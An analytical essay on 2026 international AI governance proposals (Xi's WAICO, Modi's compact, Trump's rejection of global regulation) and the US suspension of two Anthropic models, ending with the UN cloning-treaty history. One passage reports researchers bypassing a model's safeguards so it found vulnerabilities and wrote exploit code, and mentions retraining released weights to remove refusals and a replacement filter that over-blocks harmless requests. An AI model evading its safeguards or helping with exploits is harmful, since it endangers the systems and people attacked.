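Pope Francis asked for more than any of these prime ministers, and earlier. In December 2023, two months before Putin spoke to Carlson, he used his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Peace to urge nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He meant AI in its many forms, which would include much that Stubb and Støre leave out, such as software that ranks job applicants. A treaty that broad would take longer to negotiate, but it would also deal with harms that people already suffer.

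In July 2025, Pope Leo XIV, who had succeeded Francis that May, called for coordinated local and global governance of AI in a message to a UN conference in Geneva. This was a looser request than a call for a treaty. In 2026, Macron proposed an international organisation for AI at a meeting with Leo, partly to prevent a loss of control. The French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon welcomed the idea as consistent with proposals from the pope, China and about 20 other states, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*.

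The pope can approve a treaty without a parliament, and the Holy See ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the day it opened for signature in September 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. An AI treaty could easily win early support from states that have no frontier models to give up, while the states that have them stay out.

Former leaders have joined these calls. The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, issued a declaration on AI in March 2026 with other former presidents and prime ministers. Former leaders often know how treaties are made and can speak more freely than their successors, but they can no longer commit their countries to a treaty.

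King Charles III has little freedom to commit Britain to common controls, since a British monarch acts on the advice of ministers, so he has brought people together instead. On 4 December 2026, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic joined him to launch ten principles that grew out of a meeting he hosted in Scotland in September. One is that humans must always control the technology because "stakes are ultimate", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The companies' role in developing that principle is notable, but it would be more significant if the principle specified what they must do.

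At the UN on 16 September, Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The same month he proposed a risk management framework for AI. Such frameworks generally set out who must identify, measure and reduce dangers, and organisations can adopt them voluntarily before any treaty exists. He also urged experts from frontier laboratories to work with the UN's scientific panel, which released its first thematic brief on the day of the Stubb–Støre call.

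### "Years" to negotiate, and who goes first

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders have misdescribed the problem, which he sees as society losing control of the companies that make AI. He considers the technology a distraction. According to cash.ch, he says a worldwide agreement will take years to negotiate, while the companies carry on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce the laws they already have, including European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion, and to hold developers liable. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

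Some business leaders share this impatience. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain doesn't need AI laboratories' permission to look inside their models and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her view is in tension with that of European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who signed a call for new international mechanisms.

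Spielkamp is right about the delay. Enforcing existing law would be a useful start, and nothing in the leaders' plans prevents it. But it isn't enough. Liability makes a company pay after the damage, which is a poor remedy if nobody can repair the feared damage. Half of his plan also depends on the American government, and Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

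In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, made a more practical proposal. They too said that voluntary commitments are not enough, a month after six companies had signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. They also wanted frontier models kept off outside networks at first. The leaders would do well to adopt this last measure, because an inspector can check whether a computer is connected to the internet far more easily than whether a model is "under human control".

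These leaders answer the complaint about enforcement by saying that an institution has to start with whoever is willing. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, few people yet know what form the Manchester Compact will take, but British officials talk of a "coalition of the willing". Stubb and Støre evidently think similarly, since they published their text with 22 names and left it open for more.

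Leaders have not settled who should belong to such a coalition. At the G7 summit in June, Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate frontier AI together and said they ultimately wanted to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). A coalition on those terms would be quicker to form, but China and some of the governments that signed in September could hardly join. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said after the summit, "I think the consensus was we need something," which is a fair summary of how far leaders agree.

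A coalition without the United States and China can still have some power over the companies. Its members could keep a model out of their markets until independent evaluators had tested it, and the European Union alone has around 450 million people. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris one, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Using either kind of pressure would anger Washington, and some signers depend on American protection. Neither the September call nor Burnham's four guardrails include a threat to use either kind.

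## Leaders who put fair access and shared power first

Governments excluded from a coalition that controls access to the most capable AI see it very differently from its members. President Xi Jinping of China, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil all accept that AI carries serious risks, but they also worry that a few companies or states will own it and decide who else may use it. If they are right, rules that only limit AI are not enough, because poorer countries would still lack the means to build, use or inspect it.

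### Xi Jinping and the organisation in Shanghai

Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in Beijing in October 2023. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that nobody should form exclusive groups to hold others back. It also calls for tests suited to a system's level of risk, human control, and talks at the UN about an international institution. The initiative therefore already contained much of what Stubb and Burnham wanted in 2026. China also had a grievance when it made these proposals, because the United States had begun restricting its access to advanced chips in 2022.

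Xi returned to both themes on 17 July 2026 in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xinhua, the state news agency, published as *Full text* (2026). Vaid (2026) reports in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi said no single country should dominate the industry. In the milder official wording, AI should be a symphony, not "a solo performance by a single country". He was blunter about "overstretching the national security concept", which many people took as criticism of the American chip controls, according to KBC's *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance*.

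On safety, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". He added that governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". Burnham's first guardrail is nearly the same. Neither man specified which humans should be in control. This matters because a model fully controlled by one foreign company would be under human control and still frighten most governments.

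Xi's main practical proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote both cooperation and governance. More countries followed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

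The day after the ceremony, Xi said that WAICO had "come into being", and The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* called it operational. This was premature, as China's legislature ratified the agreement only on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily republished. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members, said that China was the first to ratify, and described the organisation as still being set up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree, Vesti reported on 18 November. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it probably means the decree. Still, China ratified the agreement less than four months after signing it, which is quick for a treaty.

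No G7 or EU country had signed the WAICO agreement at the time of The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, and India also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. But the two camps overlap. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the agreement in July, and their presidents signed Stubb and Støre's call in September, so they evidently see no contradiction between asking for restraint and asking for a share.

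A mapping of fifteen AI governance bodies and texts, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), concludes that AI governance is gaining a second centre of influence. aicentral notes that none of the eight Western or like-minded institutions in the mapping puts development at the centre of its work, a gap that China has moved to fill. China's foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (roughly the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), but did not mention inspecting AI models.

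Xi's own pledges are similar. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, open cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and give 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). If the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, shared the places equally, each would get about seven a year. The places won't close any gap in computing power, but they could influence standards, because officials tend to adopt the methods and tools they learned on. The Business Times also argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

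### Modi's compact

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI built on effective human oversight, safety by design and transparency, with strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Safety by design means that developers deal with dangers while they build a system. Modi also wanted technology to be centred on people more than on finance, global more than national, and open source more than exclusive.

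Modi's three prohibitions cover uses of AI, which makes them easy to support but limited in effect. Crime and terrorism are already illegal. A ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos of people, would be new in many countries, but it would need exceptions for film and satire, and governments would disagree about satire. None of the prohibitions would stop a company from building a model it could not control. That would depend on human oversight and safety by design, and Modi left the details of both to later negotiation.

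The AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 was the obvious place to negotiate Modi's compact. More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China, far more than have joined WAICO or backed the September call. India got broad support for its proposals on sharing AI but very little for those on restraining it. The declaration did not turn the compact into an agreement with prohibitions, and relied instead on voluntary initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to the basic resources of AI.

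### Three presidents at the UN

On 22 September 2026, the day after Stubb and Støre published their call, three presidents speaking at the UN General Assembly's annual debate each described a different kind of unfairness. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports all three speeches.

Lula said that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. He called failing to regulate big technology firms an unforgivable omission. Brazil under Lula was a founding signatory of WAICO, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, but Xi's Shanghai speech doesn't share his criticism of AI companies. Replacing a dominant Californian firm with one in Hangzhou would do little to address Lula's concern about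 private power.

Macron was concerned about dependence. He wanted every region to have its own computing power, language models and AI industry, and to be able to examine the systems it uses. "We must build the capacity to audit these models," he said, "rather than depend on a handful of private actors." This is among the more useful ideas in the debate, because a government that can audit a model doesn't have to rely on a rival's assurance that it is safe. An audit requires trained evaluators, enough computing power to run serious tests, and access from the developer. Macron also said that France intends to take part in the race for frontier AI. In June he had wanted to keep advanced systems from authoritarian regimes, so he evidently doesn't want to share them with every country.

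Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, was concerned with who would benefit from AI. He said it could bring new prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He promised a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would work on problems such as health and food security. Such a hub can be set up without a treaty. It would do little to keep AI under human control, though Lee did not propose it for that purpose.

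### Does sharing AI make it harder to control?

One objection to wider access is that every new owner of a dangerous technology could make a mistake. If each organisation that holds a dangerous model has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, through theft, accident or misuse, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 3 per cent with 3 holders and about 26 per cent with 30. To bring it back to 3 per cent, each of the 30 would have to reduce its own annual risk to about 0.1 per cent.

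The numbers are invented, but the pattern is real and serious for loss of control, where one failure anywhere might hurt everyone. Xi and Lula worry about a different danger, that a company or state will use superior AI to dictate to others. A single owner, even a careful one, is the worst case for that danger, and more owners make it less likely. Sharing can also reduce the first danger somewhat, since more people can look for flaws and more hospitals and banks can use AI to defend their computers. I doubt this fully offsets the risk added by more owners for the most dangerous models, but it could for weaker ones.

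Some kinds of access are riskier than others. When an agriculture ministry uses a model over the internet, the model stays with the company that runs it, which can watch for abuse and cut off a user. Offering courses, weather warnings or a seat on the body that writes the standards is safer still. Sharing the computing power to train frontier models, or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), increases the number of actors to control. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can retrain it to stop it refusing requests.

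Xi wants countries to encourage open source and to keep AI under human control at all times, but these aims can conflict. During the Shanghai conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it describes as the largest open-weight model ever built, and it planned to publish the weights ten days after Xi spoke, according to aicentral. Publishing weights is the most generous form of sharing because no foreign government can take them back. However, the developer can't take them back either if it discovers a dangerous flaw a month later.

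### Access in return for restraint

Governments that are behind in these technologies say they will not sign limits that lock in their disadvantage. Their concern has some precedent. The Indian Express points out that rich countries have used environmental standards, child labour rules and intellectual property to deny technology or restrict trade, and that safety could become another pretext for doing so.

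Whether a limit preserves the current gap between countries depends on its form. If a treaty banned training any model with more computing power than the largest training run so far, the leading country could not exceed that level, but the others could catch up if they had the money. A uniform cap therefore favours the countries behind. A rule that let existing developers keep their frontier models but barred newcomers would favour the countries ahead. The developer licences McNamara suggests could favour either group, depending on who can get one.

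The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known attempt to secure restraint by offering access to technology. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and are promised help in obtaining it, and the five nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

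Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which shows that states will accept an unequal treaty if they get something in return. India still refuses to join because it objects to the division between the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. China, which now warns of a "new historical injustice" in AI, is one of those five. India is also the standard example of the risk of sharing nuclear technology. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by jointly tightening their export rules.

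A similar bargain for AI might guarantee poorer states the use of advanced models for medicine, farming and schools, plus a share in the testing, if they agreed not to train models above a set threshold without inspection. So far, leaders have proposed the two parts separately. China has pledged access, and Xi mentioned no restraint in return, while Stubb and Støre ask for restraint and offer mainly expertise. Combining the two would be harder than it was for nuclear power, because a reactor and a bomb are different objects, while the same AI model can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

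The guarantee would also have to be credible, and an episode in June 2026 made it less so. The American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a possible way to bypass their safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Even if the security concern was sound, a health minister in Accra would conclude that access to a model running on American computers can end overnight. The minister would want a copy of the weights instead, which is the form of access a safety inspector would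 least like to grant.

### China's own export controls

In Shanghai, Xi said that China was ready to be "more open", and Chinese companies do release open-weight models. But China restricts exports too. In 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms, which pick the videos a user sees next, to its list of controlled exports. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to sell that software abroad.

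That rule is narrow, and anyone can still use the models Chinese companies have published. But the Chinese government is doing some of what Xi criticises in Washington when it decides which algorithms may leave the country. His complaint about "overstretching" national security would be stronger if he explained what the proper limit is.

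## Trump's position: national control and no global regulator

Xi has not said how far a government may go in controlling AI for national security. Donald Trump, the US president, wants Washington to decide that. On 22 September 2026, the day after Stubb and Støre published their call, he told the UN General Assembly that his country would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). He doesn't object to government control itself, because his administration had forced an American company to take its newest models offline three months before the speech.

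### The speech at the UN

Trump said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He added that whoever masters the technology first wins, as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. He promised that the United States would lead safely and responsibly and would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). That department mainly investigates and prosecutes crimes, so this would be much lighter oversight than the pre-release tests that Stubb and Støre want.

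He also announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The new name could complicate treaty drafting. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and some proposals would restrict only such systems. If American officials use the word for all AI, including simple tools such as spam filters, negotiators will first have to agree on a definition.

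Trump answered the warnings about AI by attacking the people who make them. He said that those who had predicted "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming were now predicting that AI would kill everyone. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* traces the 12 years to a 2018 UN report, which estimated how long the world had before it warmed by 1.5°C. The report did not predict that everyone would die. According to current studies, the world will pass that limit within the next few years.

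Climate scientists do not have a record of failed predictions, though such a record would be a fair reason to doubt them. Many of the people worried about AI are also not climate scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading AI companies and have both called for more regulation and slower development. Trump's comparison also doesn't show how large the danger is. The UN's scientists describe the potential for catastrophic, irreversible harm as slight but real. Trump could accept that estimate and still argue that the gains are worth the risk, which would be a stronger position than dismissing the risk.

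Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Boston 25 News that Guterres turns AI into a science-fiction film and Trump turns it into "a nonissue". This is a little hard on Guterres, who talked about killer robots but also asked the countries that lead in AI to share information on new safety risks, a specific and fairly modest request.

### The case for keeping control at home

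The argument against an international regime starts with the harm that delay would do. If AI will lead to new medicines and raise incomes as much as Trump expects, every year that a treaty delays it will mean more deaths and less wealth. Voters may never notice the loss, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived.

Vice President J. D. Vance made a similar argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies, a criticism directed largely at his European hosts.

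The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries endorsed, including China and India. It called for AI to be open, inclusive, safe and sustainable, and created no legal duties. Signing it would have cost American companies nothing directly, so the administration was probably more worried about what such declarations might lead to. Britain, then under Keir Starmer, also refused, but because it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security.

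Trump also cites the American lead in AI. On 26 September 2026, at the end of a three-day summit with Xi in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the country was ahead of China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people put the lead at two years. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. A uniform cap on new models would therefore hurt the United States most. He accepted a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, which doesn't require either side to slow down.

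A rival may also sign a treaty and then break it. In Paris, Vance told other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes never pays off in the long run. Americans who agree with him can point to the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets through hacking. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. If the same happened with a treaty on AI, the country that complied would have given up part of its lead and received nothing in return.

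Defenders of the position also think existing national law can deal with much of the harm. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI. National authorities can search offices, seize records and imprison people, and no international AI agency is likely to get those powers. Spielkamp, a critic of the AI companies, also wants governments to start by enforcing the laws they have.

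The last part of the case is sovereignty, a state's right to govern itself. American voters can remove a president who handles AI badly, but not the head of a UN agency. Trump touched on sovereignty twice in his UN speech, though not about AI. He said "There is no global government" when ruling out global taxes, and he spoke of the right to remain a sovereign nation when defending his immigration policy.

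His record suggests that he means it. He ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization on the first day of his second term and later ordered a review of its membership in hundreds of intergovernmental bodies, as The Republic's *The Latest* recounts. In January 2026 he decided to withdraw the country from 66 of them, including the UN's climate convention.

The sovereignty argument is strong against an agency that can make new rules by itself, but weaker against a treaty with a fixed text. Two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the United States can ratify it, so elected Americans would have accepted every duty in it. Most treaties also let a country leave after giving notice.

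### How far the position moved after Biden

Two years before Trump's speech, Joe Biden ended his last UN address as president with two questions about AI. He first asked, "How do we as an international community govern AI?", which assumes that it should. MS NOW quotes him as calling for an effort on AI safety as urgent as the race among countries and companies. He also wanted everyone to share the benefits fairly. He then asked whether AI would support human dignity, and warned that dictators could use it to shackle the human spirit.

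Biden had already done some of what he asked for. In October 2023 he ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. In March 2024 American diplomats led the General Assembly to its first resolution on AI, a non-binding text that passed without a vote. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. When Trump spoke of a "globalist scheme" a year later, he was therefore restating settled policy.

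Biden and Trump differed less in their policies toward rivals. Biden imposed the first broad limits on selling advanced chips to China in 2022, and he never offered to put American companies under a foreign regulator. Trump's government endorsed an international text, the New Delhi declaration, in February 2026. In his 2025 UN speech, Trump also proposed using AI to verify a ban on biological weapons, though he gave few details, according to The Washington Times (2025).

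The United States used to ask other countries how to govern AI together, but after a change of president it now tells them not to try. Other governments will remember this when they negotiate with Trump's successor. A president who favours a treaty may have only four years to get it through the Senate, and the next president may withdraw from it.

### June 2026: Washington takes two models offline

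On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Companies could choose whether to take part, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work.

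Anthropic received the export control directive on 12 June. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). American export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive's ban on foreign users also covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't reliably check each user's nationality at login, so it blocked access for everyone.

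According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable that got round its safeguards. Fable then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration.

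Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the directive denied foreigners abilities they could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese model that Washington couldn't switch off. Critics complained that the shutdown also gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

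On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable was back online worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

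The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The company also offered federal agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards so they can run their own tests before release. These commitments resemble Burnham's guardrails on openness and independent checks, except that the results go to one government.

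The American system is hard to call voluntary after this, because a company that declines an early examination now knows that the government can take its model off the market in an afternoon. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", and Altman said he did not like officials choosing the customers.

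The episode also weakens the claim that national control is accountable to voters. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures, which Congress had not passed. The Commerce Department acted without publishing a test that a model had to meet, so voters would have struggled to judge whether officials had applied the right test.

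Foreigners had even less say. When the G7 leaders met in France the following week, Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", KSAT reports. He warned that American companies could lose value if Washington could switch off their customers' access, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

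The EU concluded that it needs "technological sovereignty", according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*, and Canada's leader warned against relying on a few American firms. Neither the EU nor Canada can replace those firms soon. Mistral, the leading French developer, was seeking funding at about one fortieth of Anthropic's valuation.

The G7 governments also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced AI models. Each country's government and cybersecurity authorities would vet the organisations that want to use a model, a diplomat told Bloomberg, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*. This would be much more precise than barring all foreigners, because it could admit a French hospital while excluding a Russian spy agency. The United States could also join without accepting a global regulator. Poorer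 countries might find it harder to qualify, the kind of exclusion Xi and Lula complain about.

### Harm from abroad, and a lead that may not last

National control doesn't extend to laboratories in other countries. If a foreign developer lost control of a model, or a criminal abroad used one to attack American hospitals, the Justice Department could bring charges but might never arrest anyone. Trump's administration evidently takes such dangers seriously, since it tried to keep foreigners away from Fable.

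His supporters can reply that the United States can protect itself without a treaty by withholding chips, imposing sanctions and using its own AI to defend its networks. They can add that a treaty wouldn't stop a criminal either. Both points are fair, but chip controls mainly delay a rival, and a government that already has enough chips can ignore them. An agreement could at least give Washington information about foreign laboratories that it would otherwise have to get by spying.

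Prosecution has the same weakness as Spielkamp's liability rules, because it comes after the harm. Trump's defenders can fairly reply that in June officials acted before anyone had reported serious damage, but the model had already been public for three days. The order of 2 June would allow earlier checks, though on models nearly ready for release, which is too late if control fails during training.

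The American lead is a weaker reason to refuse limits than Trump suggests. Suppose the United States paused for six months and China cheated by carrying on at full speed. If Trump's range of one to two years is right, the United States would still be six to eighteen months ahead. A larger lead makes a short pause less risky, so someone who thinks any pause is too risky should believe that the lead is small. Kimi's success at the Fable tasks is some evidence for that, although it concerns only one narrow skill.

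The American lead in AI may shrink, so it is also most useful in negotiations now. Putin's behaviour makes some sense if he wants Russia to catch up before it bargains. Trump already has the advantage but doesn't want to use it to negotiate. The best defence of his choice is that AI could soon speed up its own development, so that a one-year lead would grow. Waiting would then improve the American position, but it would also bring the country closer to recursive self-improvement, the development that worries Burnham most, with no agreement in place.

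Some of the company heads have suggested a form of cooperation that might suit Trump better than a UN agency. In a closed session at the G7, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly called for a US-led coalition to set the rules for AI. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) describes Amodei's version in more detail. His coalition would offer members controlled access to frontier models, keep China out of the chip trade and have governments work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Trump could present this as American leadership, and allies would have a reason to accept it if it protected them from a repeat of what happened in June. But it would leave China, the only other country near the frontier, outside the rules.

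## Human cloning and gene editing: the attempts at a worldwide ban

The United States and China have already worked on a treaty about a technology they both wanted to ban. From 2001 to 2005, the UN discussed a convention against human cloning. All 191 members agreed that nobody should clone a child, according to WWRN's *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year*, but they produced no treaty because they could not agree about embryos cloned for other purposes.

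### From Dolly to Denver

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, the first adult mammal ever cloned. They had moved the nucleus of one of its cells into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed (somatic cell nuclear transfer), producing a lamb named Dolly. People immediately asked whether a human would be next.

US President Bill Clinton responded within days, barring federal agencies on 4 March from paying for any cloning of human beings (*Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, 1997). His order did not cover private laboratories, so he asked them for a voluntary moratorium while a bioethics commission studied the question. Like Putin later, he made a nuclear comparison, saying that the discovery carried burdens as well as benefits, "like the splitting of the atom". In June he sent Congress a bill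 to outlaw any attempt to create a person by Dolly's method (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997), but Congress never passed it.

French law already banned cloning, President Jacques Chirac said in April, and "the key problem is outlawing it around the world." Los Angeles Times' *France's Chirac to Seek Ban on Human Cloning* (1997) reports that he promised to raise the matter at the June summit of the big industrial countries in Denver. On the same day, Germany's main research association called for a comprehensive worldwide ban, while some American and British scientists were defending the cloning of human cells for medicine. This argument, which later split the UN, had begun two months after Dolly's debut.

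Chirac got one sentence on cloning in the communiqué of the Denver Summit of the Eight (1997). In it, the leaders of the seven industrial countries and Russia agreed that they needed domestic measures and "close international cooperation" to stop anyone from using nuclear transfer "to create a child". The sentence appears between passages on terrorism and the space station, and it names no treaty, forum or date. But the phrase "to create a child" was well chosen, since it covers the one practice that all eight governments opposed and leaves out laboratory work on cells and embryos.

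### A ban on one practice or two

France and Germany took the issue of human cloning to the UN in 2001. That December the General Assembly set up a committee, open to every member, to agree on a mandate for negotiating a treaty. The committee heard from experts in genetics and bioethics in February 2002 but then could not agree on what the treaty should cover.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb to produce a child. In research cloning, which supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the cloned embryo in a dish for a few days and then remove its stem cells, which destroys the embryo. These cells can develop into many kinds of tissue. Researchers hoped to clone a patient's cells in this way and grow replacement tissue that the patient's body would not reject.

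The French and German governments proposed to ban only reproductive cloning because they thought a treaty that also banned research cloning would never get enough support, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Germany had banned both at home. The two governments thought a narrow treaty would still be valuable, partly as a structure for later rules on human genetics.

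Costa Rica and the United States wanted to ban both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. By 2003 their proposal had 45 sponsors, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and the Philippines. Belgium had taken over the narrower proposal to ban only reproductive cloning, which had 14 sponsors, including Britain, China, Japan and Brazil, as the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records. The Washington Times (2003) noted that the American proposal was stricter than American law.

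The moral case for a total ban starts from the belief that an embryo is a human life. To anyone who holds that belief, the narrow treaty is worse than incomplete, because it would let scientists make cloned embryos but forbid anyone to let one be born, so every cloned embryo would have to die. President George W. Bush told the General Assembly in September 2004, "No human life should ever be produced or destroyed for the benefit of another" (*Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2004). Catholic News Agency (2004) reports that Costa Rica's president, Abel Pacheco, a doctor, asked the same session for binding rules to protect human life from conception.

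Other arguments did not depend on that belief. Italy said that once laboratories held large numbers of cloned embryos, nobody could ensure that none would be implanted in a womb, according to *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN* by C-Fam, which campaigned for the total ban. Nigeria feared that poor countries would have to supply the embryos for rich countries' research, which would in practice mean buying eggs from poor women.

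Italy had a point, because under a total ban an inspector who found a cloned embryo would not have to work out what it was for, as they would under a narrow ban. But a doctor willing to implant a cloned embryo in secret would probably be willing to make one in secret too. Licensed laboratories can also keep count of their embryos, as British ones already had to.

Sixty-six scientific academies backed the narrow ban. Its supporters argued that research cloning might lead to treatments for very sick people. They also pointed out that the narrow treaty would not oblige any country to allow research cloning. Belgium's text required each state to control it by a ban, a moratorium or legislation, so Costa Rica could have kept it illegal. Supporters also thought the danger was urgent, because in December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby. The company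 never offered proof, but its claim showed that someone wanted to clone a human.

### The vote of 6 November 2003

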